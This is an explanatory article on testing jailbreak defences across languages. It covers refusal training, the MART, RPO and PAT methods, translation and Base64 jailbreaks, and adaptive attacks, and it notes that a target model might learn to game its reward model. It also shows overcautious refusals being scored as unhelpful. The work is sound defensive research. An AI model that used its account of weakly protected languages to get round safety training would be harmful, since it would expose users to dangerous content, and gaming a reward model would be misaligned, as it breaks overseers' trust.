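# Jailbreak defences beyond English: how they are tested and what systematic multilingual red-teaming requires

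## What is a jailbreak defence, and what changes when it is tested in another language?

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safety training should prevent, such as practical help with a crime. A jailbreak defence is a change to the model, its input or the filters around it, meant to make jailbreaks fail. Developers look for weak points by red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave, so that they can measure and repair the faults. Most of this work has been in English. Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) observed in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* that most attacks and defences had been tested in no other language, although the models answer in many.

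### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It does not teach the model to follow or decline instructions.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the steps by which OpenAI turned the predictor GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote model answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time. From these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a reward model: a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer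 and returns a single score. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y₁* and a less preferred answer *y₂*, training the reward model *r* means making this quantity small, on average over all pairs:

−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. In the last step, the assistant answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Later developers have varied the method, but fine-tuning on instructions is still standard, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

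InstructGPT's training prioritised helpfulness, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. Training a model to refuse requires separate data, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its openly released chat models, describes how Meta collected them. Annotators first wrote prompts that they expected to draw unsafe answers, along with the safe answers that the model should give. After a few thousand of these demonstrations, Meta switched to comparisons, in which an annotator wrote an adversarial prompt and picked the safest of several answers from the model. Meta used these choices to train a safety reward model, then applied reinforcement learning as before.

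A model refuses because people showed it examples of refusing, and each example is written in a particular language. More than 96% of the InstructGPT dataset was English. Meta's guidelines, however, listed non-English prompts among the attack styles its annotators should try, which suggests that the company already saw language as a possible weak point.

### Where a defence can act

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define a jailbreak attack in terms of two prompts. The first, *P*, requests something the model has learned to refuse. The attacker submits a modified prompt, *P′*, hoping for an on-topic answer to *P*. The developer can defend against this by changing the model's weights, changing the text that reaches the model, or filtering inputs and outputs.

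Changing a model's weights requires further training, usually on successful attacks paired with the refusals the model should have given. MART, for example, pits an attacking model against the model being protected. The change applies wherever the model runs, but Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* that retraining a large model is expensive.

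Defending a model by adding text to the prompt takes fewer resources. Before a prompt reaches the model, the developer can add a reminder to behave safely, or a defensive prefix or suffix, which is a short string of tokens optimised to strengthen refusal. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) and prompt adversarial tuning (PAT, by Mo and colleagues) both use such strings.

A filter checks prompts or answers without changing the model itself. It may be a simple statistical test or a guard model, which is a separate model that blocks harmful prompts or answers. When Mo and colleagues attacked the open chat model Vicuna-7B in English, a filter that detects unreadable strings cut the success rate of one attack, which relies on such strings, from 92% to zero. The four other attacks succeeded just as often as without the filter, between 55% and 79% of the time. A defence score is therefore specific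 to the attack tested, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to hold across languages either.

### One test run, in English and then in Bengali

In English, a run goes roughly like this. The tester takes a harmful request from a fixed list; Atil and colleagues used 200 from a public collection called HarmBench and 520 from another called AdvBench. Put plainly, with no jailbreak technique added, the request is a standard query. The tester may instead combine it with an attack. The prompt passes through whatever defence is in place and the model answers, usually with its randomness turned down so that a second run will give much the same result. A judge, who may be a person or another model, then labels the answer as safe, unsafe or invalid, the last meaning that it is incoherent or beside the point. The attack success rate is

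attack success rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful prompts submitted

Some papers call the attack success rate the unsafe rate or violation rate, and also use it for standard queries, which strictly involve no attack. To measure a defence's effect, researchers run the whole list of prompts with and without it and calculate how far the rate drops.

Repeating the run in Bengali requires translating the requests, and a bad translation could lose the harmful meaning altogether. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 English requests into nine languages, with other native speakers checking a sample. When they used machine translations instead, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%, so translation quality mattered little for that model and those requests. But both sets of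 translations came from requests written in English, which may not be what a Bengali speaker would think of asking.

A jailbreak attack adds its own text to the harmful request, so the tester has to decide whether to translate that text as well. When Deng and colleagues translated only the request and left a widely shared attack in English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 80.92% of prompts on average. Translating the attack too lowered the figure to 58.66%, with the largest drops in the languages for which the model had the least training text. They guess that the model did not fully understand the translated instructions. If they are right, the lower figure reflects poor comprehension, and a tester who had run only the fully translated version could easily have mistaken it for better safety.

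The developer may also have built the defence with English data, by training the weights on English refusals, choosing the added tokens for their effect on English prompts, or fitting the filter to English answers. Bengali input then falls outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the defence. It may still work, but the English test gives no direct evidence either way.

A model given a Bengali prompt may also reply in another language. Deng and colleagues found that, of the three open models they tried, Llama 2's chat model had the lowest unsafe rate, but it also gave far more invalid answers and tended to reply in English. Atil and colleagues noticed unwanted code-switching, the mixing of languages within one message, in some of GPT-4o's unsafe Turkish answers.

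The judge has to assess answers in whatever language the model uses. Deng and colleagues machine-translated every answer into English and had GPT-4 judge the translations. In a preliminary check, its verdicts agreed closely with those of human evaluators, but the humans had read the same translations, so the check could not detect anything lost in translation. Atil and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the original text because this was more accurate in their early trials. They also asked native speakers to label 100 answers per language, but had not yet found anyone to label the Swahili answers.

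The measured rate also depends on which answers the denominator includes. Deng and colleagues divide unsafe answers by all answers, and the HarmBench figures of Atil and colleagues move in half-point steps, which fits a denominator of all 200 requests. An invalid answer therefore lowers the rate just as a refusal does. Suppose that in English a model refuses 190 of 200 requests and answers 10 harmfully, a rate of 5%. In Bengali it refuses 110, answers 30 harmfully and gives 60 answers that make no sense. The Bengali rate is 15%, so the language gap, the difference from English under the same test, is 10 points. Among the 140 Bengali answers that made sense, however, 21% were harmful. If the next version of the model writes better Bengali but refuses no more readily, its measured rate will rise towards 21% even though its safety training has not changed.

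### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Researchers classify languages by how much text in each language a model has probably learned from. Deng and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to pretrain most large models. They call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. The archive's figures come from an automatic detector that can recognise 160 languages and assigns a primary language to each HTML page.

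Whether a language is high-resource or low-resource depends on how much people have published in it on the web in a form that crawlers collect, not on how many people speak it. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers by Deng and colleagues' count and is still low-resource, while Italian, with far fewer, is high-resource. According to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 49.5% of websites were in English in August 2026, and Spanish was second with 6.0%.

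The labels only approximate how much text in each language a given model was trained on, and sometimes they do so poorly. Meta reported that 89.70% of the documents in Llama 2's pretraining data were in English, 0.17% in German, 0.13% in Chinese and 0.08% in Vietnamese. Under the same thresholds, English would be the only high-resource language in that data, and Vietnamese, which Deng and colleagues class as high-resource, would fall into the lowest group. Meta's list, which stops at 0.005%, does not include Arabic, Turkish or Bengali. The labels also cover only pretraining text. They don't measure how many refusals in each language were included in a model's safety training, which may matter more for predicting its behaviour under attack.

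### The same sentence from two users

Suppose someone in Dhaka asks a model about self-harm in Bengali, the language she speaks. If the model answers with harmful detail, she has bypassed its safety training without trying to, and probably without knowing that it would have refused an English speaker. Deng and colleagues call this the unintentional scenario. In their intentional scenario, the user wants the harmful answer and adds an attack to the translated request. An attacker can also choose Bengali simply because the model is weakly protected in that language. He doesn't need to know Bengali, since free services can translate both the request and the answer.

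The two may submit the same sentence. It is a standard query when she sends it but a jailbreak when he does, because he has translated his original prompt, making it a modified prompt *P′* in the sense of Wei and colleagues. The model receives identical tokens and cannot tell the two cases apart, so a fix that makes it refuse in Bengali both protects her and hinders him.

The two users' risks still need different measurements, and an average across languages is a poor measure of either. Her risk is the rate of unsafe answers in Bengali. Because he can try a list of languages until one works, his risk is the chance that at least one does, which can't be lower than the rate in the weakest language on the list. With plain requests and no added attack, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 5.96% of Deng and colleagues' prompts on average over nine languages, but 27.30% of the requests produced an unsafe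 answer in at least one language.

### Abilities that reach further than safety training

Why should a model that refuses in English comply in Bengali? Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that most later work takes as its starting point, which they call mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does. A model therefore acquires abilities in areas where nobody has trained it to refuse, and a harmful request from such an area gets a competent answer with no safety considerations attached. They list translation into other languages among the inputs that can have this effect, although their main demonstration used an artificial transformation of text and not a natural language. (Their other explanation, competing objectives, concerns prompts that set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe, and has no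 special connection with language.)

This leaves three possibilities for any language. If the model can neither follow the request nor recognise it as harmful, the answer is invalid. If it can do both, it refuses. The dangerous languages are those the model handles well enough to be useful but in which it does not reliably refuse. On this view, the least-resourced languages need not be the most dangerous, and a model that improves in a language can become more dangerous there unless its safety improves at the same pace. For defences, Wei and colleagues propose safety-capability parity, the principle that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, which rules out relying on an English-only filter for a model that can write Bengali.

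There is a serious case for expecting safety training in English to carry over to other languages. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages even though its fine-tuning data contained very few of them, and Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had generalised the notion of following instructions. If instruction-following can carry over from English, refusal might too, and Wei and colleagues note that developers had claimed this for safety training. The question is still open. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes mismatched generalisation as a prominent hypothesis, but also describes the reasons safeguards fail as insufficiently understood. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, by Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, describes the problem more broadly as a failure of safety to carry over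 between inputs with the same meaning, and its examples include new translation-based attacks.

Testing is therefore needed to find out whether a defence's score in English predicts how well it works in other languages. Those tests need to measure both how much the defence reduces the attack success rate and how often attacks still succeed. Suppose a defence cuts the attack success rate in English from 40% to 10%. In Bengali it might cut the rate from 60% to 15%, which is the same proportional reduction but leaves Bengali speakers with more risk. Or it might cut the rate from 60% to 55% and be close to useless. The published English result would be the same in both cases.

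## How does MART train a model against attacks, and in which language?

MART (multi-round automatic red-teaming) trains a model on attacks that another model writes. When it appeared in November 2023, developers still relied largely on people for red-teaming. Meta, for example, had used more than 350 people to red-team its Llama 2 chat models. Researchers had already trained language models to attack other models, but mainly to find faults, not to repair them. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), at Meta and the University of Illinois, designed MART to do both. In each round, an attacking model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and the results are used to retrain both models.

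### Two models, seed prompts and two scores

Both models began as LLaMA-65B, a text predictor from Meta with 65 billion weights. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned it to follow instructions, using 2,852 examples from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection of conversations, and 1,000 from LIMA, a set of questions and answers from web forums and expert writers. They filtered out toxic and other inappropriate material, so the starting model had little safety training.

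The researchers also collected about 2,400 handwritten adversarial seed prompts, without answers. Each had a topic, such as illegal activities, and a style of asking. They used about 1,700 seeds for training and kept the rest as a test set called SafeEval. Before the first round, they trained the attacking model on pairs of seeds with the same topic and style, to produce one when given the other. It could then write variations on any prompt that had worked.

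The target model is trained on its own answers rather than on safe answers written by people. The answers are selected using scores from two reward models from the Llama 2 project. One scores safety and the other helpfulness, because a model trained for safety alone may become overcautious. In one of the paper's examples, the target refused to write an insulting tweet in two short sentences. This answer scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was excluded from training. Another answer explained that tax evasion is illegal and described legal ways to pay less tax. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it passed.

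### One round of the loop

In plain pseudocode, the method runs as follows:

```
pool = seed prompts

repeat for each round:
    attacker writes new prompts similar to those in the pool

    for each new prompt:
        target writes an answer
        S = safety score of the answer
        H = helpfulness score of the answer

        if S is below the attack threshold:
            record the prompt as a successful attack
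        otherwise, if S > 0.8 and H > 0.4:
            save the prompt and answer as a model answer

    train attacker to turn old prompts into the successful new ones
    train target on the model answers
    pool = successful attacks
```

Answers that meet neither condition are not used to train either model. Ge and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and got the best results with 0.8 and 0.4, although safety and helpfulness changed little across the range. They do not state the attack threshold, but when measuring results they count any answer with a safety score below 0.5 as a violation.

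Too few answers passed in the first round, so MART generated more by putting a safety reminder in front of each prompt. In the last round, it sampled several answers per prompt for the same reason. MART stopped after four rounds, when only 10.2% of the attacker's new prompts still drew unsafe answers and it could no longer collect enough training data.

### Results after four rounds

The table shows the percentage of prompts that led to a violating response, as scored by the safety reward model and by human annotators. Anthropic Harmless is a separate set of 2,312 adversarial prompts, used to test whether the training carries over to attacks from another source.

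| Model | SafeEval, human | Anthropic Harmless, human | SafeEval, reward model | Anthropic Harmless, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before MART | 17.2 | 12.1 | 31.4 | 26.7 |
| After four rounds | 8.0 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
| ChatGPT | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 chat, 70B | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

MART brought a barely protected model close to the commercial systems of 2023 with a fraction of the human effort. About 60% of the improvement on SafeEval, as measured by the reward model, came in the first round, when the violation rate fell to 15.4%. Helpfulness scores on ordinary questions from the same annotators were 3% to 4% lower after round four than after round one, and scores on AlpacaEval, a public set of instructions, hardly changed.

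Violations on SafeEval fell by 84.7% when scored by the reward model, but by only a little over half when scored by human annotators. The same reward model had selected the training data, and Ge and colleagues recognised that the target model might learn to score well without becoming safer. They ran the human evaluation to check for this, and concluded that the two evaluations broadly agreed on which models were safer.

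They agreed much less on individual answers. After training, annotators flagged 8.0% of SafeEval answers and the reward model flagged 4.8%. If both rated the same answers, the reward model must have missed at least 40% of those that the annotators considered harmful. Before training, it flagged too many answers instead, and at least 45% of those it flagged were acceptable to the annotators. MART's training may not have caused the missed violations, since the reward model missed at least as large a share for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2. However, these errors were measured on a test set that was probably almost all English.

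### What is known about the languages

The clearest evidence of MART's training language is its instruction data, for which Ge and colleagues kept only high-quality English responses from the several that Open Assistant offers for each instruction. They report no results by language for any of their test sets, and their suggestions for future work include reinforcement learning and longer conversations but not other languages.

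It is harder to tell which languages the seed prompts use. Ge and colleagues followed the collection process in *Llama 2*, which listed non-English languages among the styles of attack. Some of the 2,400 seeds may therefore be in other languages, and since the attacker imitates the style of its examples, it may have written more of them. The paper does not report how many prompts were non-English. Its only published example involving another language is an English request for swear words in English and Spanish. The target model complied, and the safety reward model correctly rated the answer unsafe, with a score of 0.02, but the English swear words alone would have justified that score.

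The reward models matter most, because they determine what both models learn. Meta trained them on about 1.4 million comparisons of its own, along with public datasets, and gives no breakdown by language. Its red-teaming exercises included non-English prompts but targeted answers in English, and data from those exercises went into reward-model training. The safety reward model was therefore probably trained on few harmful answers in other languages. On Meta's safety test set, it picked the answer that annotators preferred only 64.5% of the time, though this rose to 94.3% where they considered one answer significantly better. No equivalent figures exist for Bengali or any other single language.

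### What happens when the safety score is unreliable

Suppose a developer runs the same loop in Bengali with a safety reward model that often misses harm in Bengali text. A harmful answer that scores as safe does not count as a successful attack, so the attacker never learns from the prompt that produced it. If the answer also scores as helpful, the loop trains the target to repeat it.

The helpfulness score does little to filter out harmful answers, because a harmful answer often does exactly what the user asked. The list of swear words scored 0.61 for helpfulness, well above the threshold of 0.4, and only its safety score kept it out of the training set. The curt refusal of the insulting tweet failed on helpfulness. A harmful answer that is wrongly scored as safe may therefore be more likely to be selected than a plain refusal.

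The following numbers are invented. In each language, the attacker writes 1,000 prompts, and the target answers 300 harmfully and 700 safely. The attack threshold is 0.5. The reward model judges safe answers the same way in both languages and never flags one as harmful. The languages differ only in how often it flags harmful answers.

| Invented example | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 300 | 300 |
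| Harmful answers recorded as successful attacks | 270 | 90 |
| Harmful answers saved as model answers | 12 | 120 |
| Safe answers saved as model answers | 315 | 315 |
| Harmful share of the target's training set | 3.7% | 27.6% |

In English, the target produces harmful answers 30% of the time and then trains on a set that is 3.7% harmful, which should make it considerably safer. In Bengali the training set is 27.6% harmful, so the target mostly rehearses what it already does. Whether a round helps or hurts depends on two pass rates. Let *u* be the share of answers that are harmful, *a* the fraction of harmful answers that pass both thresholds, and *b* the fraction of safe answers that do. Then

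harmful share of the training set = *ua* ÷ ( *ua* + (1 − *u*)*b* )

This is lower than *u* only if *a* is lower than *b*. In the example, *a* is 4% in English and 40% in Bengali, while *b* is 45% in both. If the helpfulness reward model also scored Bengali poorly and let through only 210 of the safe answers, *b* would fall to 30% and the training set would be 36% harmful. The target would then be learning from a larger share of harmful answers than its own output contains. Fine-tuning does not copy the proportions of its data exactly, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but do not predict an attack success rate.

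The developer might not notice, because 90 recorded attacks out of 1,000 would give a measured violation rate of 9% in Bengali, already below the level at which Ge and colleagues stopped, when the true rate was 30%. Further rounds would not necessarily correct this, because the attacker would learn only from harms that the reward model can detect in Bengali and would not be rewarded for exploring the rest.

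If the reward model instead scores safe Bengali answers as unsafe, harmless prompts enter the pool of successful attacks and the target model loses good answers it could have learned from. The measured rate would then be too high, which would at least give the developer a reason to look more closely.

*MART* does not examine how badly Meta's reward models score Bengali. A developer could find out by having Bengali speakers label a sample of answers before training, and could use the same labels to correct the measured rate. Translating the answers into English before scoring, as Deng and colleagues did, might also help, with the same risk that the translation loses the harmful meaning.

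### The methods that followed

MART is now mainly a point of comparison. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to conversations of up to five turns, in which an attacker can hide a harmful aim behind a series of milder questions. Its attacking model reasons about the conversation before each message, and the target model's training takes account of how the conversation ends as well as the next answer.

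They ran both methods on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. The final MTSA attacker succeeded 74.5% of the time against the original model, 48.5% after three rounds of MART and 23.5% after three rounds of MTSA. That test favours MTSA because its target model had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker. On BeaverTails, a separate safety benchmark, the rate fell from 24.5% to 15.5% with MART and to 11.5% with MTSA. MART also lowered the model's AlpacaEval score from 78.35 to 74.81, a larger drop than Ge and colleagues saw on the same benchmark with their much larger model. MTSA's main results, like MART's, are not broken down by language.

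Later methods mostly use reinforcement learning, so that the attacker and defender adapt to each other throughout training. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) treats safety training as a continuing game between the two models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) rewards the attacker after each turn of a conversation, to help it respond to what the defender has just written. *ReSI* (2026) can revise its choice of attack sources, training methods and data in every round.

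*TriPlay-RL* (2026) is more directly relevant to the problem of a faulty judge. It also trains the evaluator inside the loop, using labels from a majority vote among several experts. This could keep the evaluator from falling behind as attacks change. It would help in Bengali only if most of the experts could judge Bengali answers, because the evaluator would learn any errors that the majority shared.

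Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) automated red-teaming in several languages in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, but they present their method as a way to find unsafe prompts, not to retrain the model. The nearest thing to a multilingual successor to MART is OpenAI's *GPT-Red*. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a varied group of defenders and used its attacks in training GPT-5.6. They worked mainly on prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts text that overrides the developer's or user's instructions, and to a lesser extent on jailbreaks.

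Wallace and colleagues say that their training tasks for injections typed into a chat cover a broader mix of languages than earlier datasets, though their headline results are not broken down by language. In those tasks, a program can check whether the attack worked, such as whether the model revealed a PIN, with little understanding of the surrounding language. Jailbreaks can't be checked this way, so Wallace and colleagues train on them by scoring each answer against a description of the most harmful answer possible. Scores for Bengali answers, for example, are therefore only as reliable as the judge's understanding of Bengali.

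## How do RPO and PAT protect a model with a few added tokens, and do they work outside English?

MART retrains the whole target model. Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) and prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) leave the model's weights unchanged and search once, in advance, for a defensive suffix or prefix. Neither search uses a reward model, so unreliable safety scores in Bengali can't distort the result as they could with MART. But both searches depend on example requests and refusals, and both teams used English ones.

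### Searching for the right tokens

A language model assigns a probability to any text that might follow a prompt. Both methods score a candidate string by how probable it makes a chosen target answer, such as a refusal:

loss = −log p( target answer | prompt with the string added )

The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. If a model has a 1% chance of producing the refusal, the loss is 4.6, and at 50% it is 0.7.

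A program has to swap a token for another one because it can't adjust it slightly, as it can a weight. RPO and PAT choose the swaps using a method from an attack called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which looks for a string that makes a model comply. At each step, the program estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens for a position, tries a random selection of candidates and keeps the best. The procedure doesn't favour real words, so the finished string usually looks like gibberish.

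### RPO: preparing for the worst of several jailbreaks

Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, assume an attacker who can try one jailbreak after another until something works. A defence should therefore hold against whichever jailbreak is most effective. For a harmful request, let *A* be the set of all its jailbroken versions. With the defensive suffix written as *s*, the objective is

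choose *s* to minimise L_safe( *x\** + *s* ), where *x\** is the version *x* in *A* that minimises L_adv( *x* + *s* )

L_safe is the loss for a refusal and L_adv is the loss for a harmful answer. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the version of the request that, with the suffix in place, is most likely to draw a harmful answer. In the outer problem, the defender tries to make the model refuse even that version.

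No program can search all of *A*, so Zhou and colleagues used three attacks: GCG; PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting the request in response to the target's answers; and a handwritten template from a website where people shared jailbreaks. Every 50 steps, their program attaches the current suffix to each request, runs GCG and PAIR again, and keeps whichever attack gives the lowest adversarial loss. Between these selections, it replaces suffix tokens to lower the safe loss. Zhou and colleagues optimised a 20-token suffix this way for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B, using 25 instructions from AdvBench, which took a few hours on one GPU.

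They then attached the same suffix to other models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose weights they could not access. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, without and with RPO. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests and HarmBench has 400. The HarmBench average covers six attacks, four of which were not used in the search.

| Model | JailbreakBench, PAIR | HarmBench, PAIR | HarmBench, average |
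|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82 → 16 | 50.3 → 32.5 | 48.0 → 29.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 → 0 | 9.4 → 5.0 | 9.7 → 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76 → 6 | 36.3 → 29.4 | 27.2 → 18.5 |
| GPT-4 | 50 → 6 | 33.8 → 31.2 | 19.2 → 15.7 |

RPO defended against PAIR on JailbreakBench at least as well as every other defence in the comparison. On HarmBench, it barely helped GPT-4. Nearly two-thirds of the small drop in GPT-4's average attack success rate came from GCG, and the average over the other five attacks fell only from 18.6% to 17.0%.

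The PAIR results are the most informative, because RPO had trained against PAIR. On GPT-4, the suffix cut PAIR's success rate by 44 points on one benchmark but by only 2.6 on HarmBench. Both benchmarks are in English, so most of the benefit disappeared without a change of language. There may be several reasons, since the benchmarks differ in their judges as well as their requests. Zhou and colleagues point to HarmBench's wider range of harms, which includes copyright infringement and requests that refer to a supplied context. The 25 training instructions cover neither.

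RPO also failed against one attack used to optimise it. On Vicuna, the handwritten template still worked 70% of the time, down from 79%, whereas having a model rephrase each prompt cut the rate to 15%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the suffix helped so little because Vicuna, an older model, had too little safety training. They argue more generally that RPO strengthens a model's existing tendency to refuse. If they are right, the suffix should help least in languages where the model has learned to refuse least, which is where a defence is most needed.

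When the attacker could optimise against the suffix itself, PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose from 16% to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Both attacks still failed completely on Llama-2-7B. Zhou and colleagues did not run these adaptive attacks on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

The suffix slightly worsens ordinary responses. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions scored out of 10, Vicuna fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4 from 9.32 to 9.20. Models sometimes remarked on the strange text at the end of a short question, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer prompts, reasoning that stronger attacks also make prompts longer. This is risky for a multilingual service, because a harmful request in Bengali can be an attack without any extra text, and a short one would reach the model without the suffix.

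All of RPO's training instructions, benchmarks and published examples are in English. Zhou and colleagues list images, agents and deception among the things RPO does not cover, but don't mention other languages.

### Does RPO's theory cover a change of language?

Zhou and colleagues also offer mathematical guarantees, which might seem to fill the gap left by the missing tests. They define the benefit of RPO as the difference between the defended and undefended attack success rates, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these guarantees concerns new requests and a known attack. If the *n* training requests are a random sample from some distribution, then for any margin ε

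probability( benefit on the sample − benefit on the whole distribution ≥ ε ) ≤ exp( −2*n*ε² )

With 25 requests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.24. A suffix that cut the attack success rate by 60 points on its training requests would be guaranteed to cut it by only about 36 points on other requests of the same kind. Even this is generous, because in the formula the defender can pick the best response to each request separately, while the real method has to find one suffix for all of them.

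The guarantee applies only to requests from the same distribution as the sample. Someone drawing at random from a list of English instructions will never draw one in Bengali. A standard inequality shows what is left once the distribution changes. For any safety score between 0 and 1,

average score in Bengali ≥ average score in English − *d*

where *d* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of prompts. Take the set of all prompts written in English. Its probability is 1 under one distribution and 0 under the other, so *d* is 1 and the inequality permits any result at all. This is no reason to predict that the suffix will fail in Bengali. It means that any success there would come from how the model relates the two languages, which the theory does not describe.

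One could instead treat translation as an attack. Zhou and colleagues define *A* to include every modification that fits within the maximum prompt length, so it includes translation into Bengali. In theory, RPO therefore already optimises against Bengali, but the program uses only three attacks, none of which involves translation.

Zhou and colleagues do have a theorem for unseen attacks. In their November 2024 preprint it reads, with probability at least 1 − δ,

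benefit against the new attack ≥ benefit on the sample − √( log(1/δ) ÷ 2*n* ) + *np*

Here *p* is the probability that the new attack is stronger than the training attack on a given request. The formula adds *np*, so the guaranteed benefit grows as the new attack gets stronger, but according to the accompanying text, a stronger attack may make RPO less effective. The text must be right, because the formula can produce impossible values. With 25 requests and a new attack that is stronger on 10% of them, *np* is 2.5. Even if the suffix had no benefit on the sample, the formula would guarantee a benefit above 2, although the maximum possible benefit is 1.

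Changing the plus to a minus would not fix the theorem, because its definition of the benefit is flawed. The definition compares an undefended model facing the new attack with a defended model facing the training attack. If the training attack succeeds 10% of the time against the defended model, and the new attack succeeds 90% of the time against the undefended one, the calculated benefit is 80 percentage points, whether the new attack breaks the defended model 5% of the time or 90%. A stronger new attack increases the calculated benefit because it succeeds more often against the undefended model.

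A weaker statement is safe:

success rate of the new attack ≤ success rate of the training attack + *q*

Both rates are for the defended model, and *q* is the share of requests on which only the new attack succeeds. This is true by simple counting, but finding *q* for Bengali requires testing in Bengali. Zhou and colleagues say in the abstract of the conference version that their theory and experiments both show improved robustness to unknown jailbreaks. Their English experiments modestly support this claim, but the theorem in the preprint does not support it for a new language or any other unseen attack.

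### PAT: training a prefix against a moving attack

Mo and colleagues put their string before the user's prompt and train it against a single attack string that keeps changing. They also train on harmless questions, which RPO does not. Write *d* for the defensive prefix, *x* for a harmful request, *a* for the attack string and *b* for a harmless question. PAT alternates between two updates:

attack: choose *a* to minimise L( *d* + *x* + *a*, harmful answer )

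defence: choose *d* to minimise α · L( *d* + *b*, useful answer ) + (1 − α) · L( *d* + *x* + *a*, refusal )

L(prompt, answer) is the loss for that answer to that prompt. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances usefulness against safety. When Mo and colleagues lowered α on Vicuna-7B, attacks failed more often but the model did worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Lengthening the prefix also made attacks fail more often, though a very long one could make the model less useful.

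The main experiments used a 15-token prefix and a 20-token attack string, and updated both for 100 rounds. The harmful examples were 25 prompts from AdvBench, and the model's own answers to those prompts, with no attack added, served as the target refusals. The harmless examples were 100 questions from MS MARCO, a collection of queries that people had typed into Bing.

Averaged over five attacks, the attack success rate fell from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. Four of the five attacks were not used in training. Mo and colleagues also optimised a prefix on two versions of Vicuna and applied it to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The average success rate fell from 42.2% to 2.6% on GPT-3.5 and from 15.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4. MT-Bench scores rose slightly on the open models but dropped on the closed ones, from 9.32 to 8.77 for GPT-4.

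Simpler defences came close on some models. A self-reminder, a plain English instruction to put safety before helpfulness, cut the average attack success rate on Llama-2-7B to 1.4%, but it made no difference to any of the five attacks on Vicuna-7B. This fits Zhou and colleagues' idea that added text mostly brings out refusals the model has already learned. However, PAT's success on Vicuna shows that an optimised string can draw more refusals from a weakly trained model than a plain instruction can.

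These results assume that the attacker does not know the prefix. When Mo and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of it, between 18% and 37% of attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded, depending on the attack method. The average over the four methods was about 25%, compared with about 2% when the prefix was secret. On Llama-2-7B, the range was 9% to 15%. The prefix still helped, since the same attacks succeeded 55% to 92% of the time on an unprotected Vicuna-7B, but much of the protection depended on secrecy. RPO's adaptive results look better, but the two teams used different versions of Vicuna and different attack settings, so we can't tell from these figures which defence is stronger.

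### The Bengali test

PAT's paper includes the only known test of either method in a language other than English. Mo and colleagues tested PAT against five types of jailbreak written by people. Two of them rely on mismatched generalisation, Wei and colleagues' idea that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. One is a request written in Bengali, for which Mo and colleagues cite Deng and colleagues, and the other is a request in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

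| Defence | GPT-3.5, Bengali | GPT-4, Bengali | GPT-3.5, Base64 | GPT-4, Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 9 | 32 | 13 |
| Example of a refusal | 3 | 3 | 27 | 5 |
| Self-reminder | 4 | 2 | 13 | 6 |
| SmoothLLM | 6 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| PAT | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The refusal example is a short English exchange, placed before the prompt, in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and combines the results.

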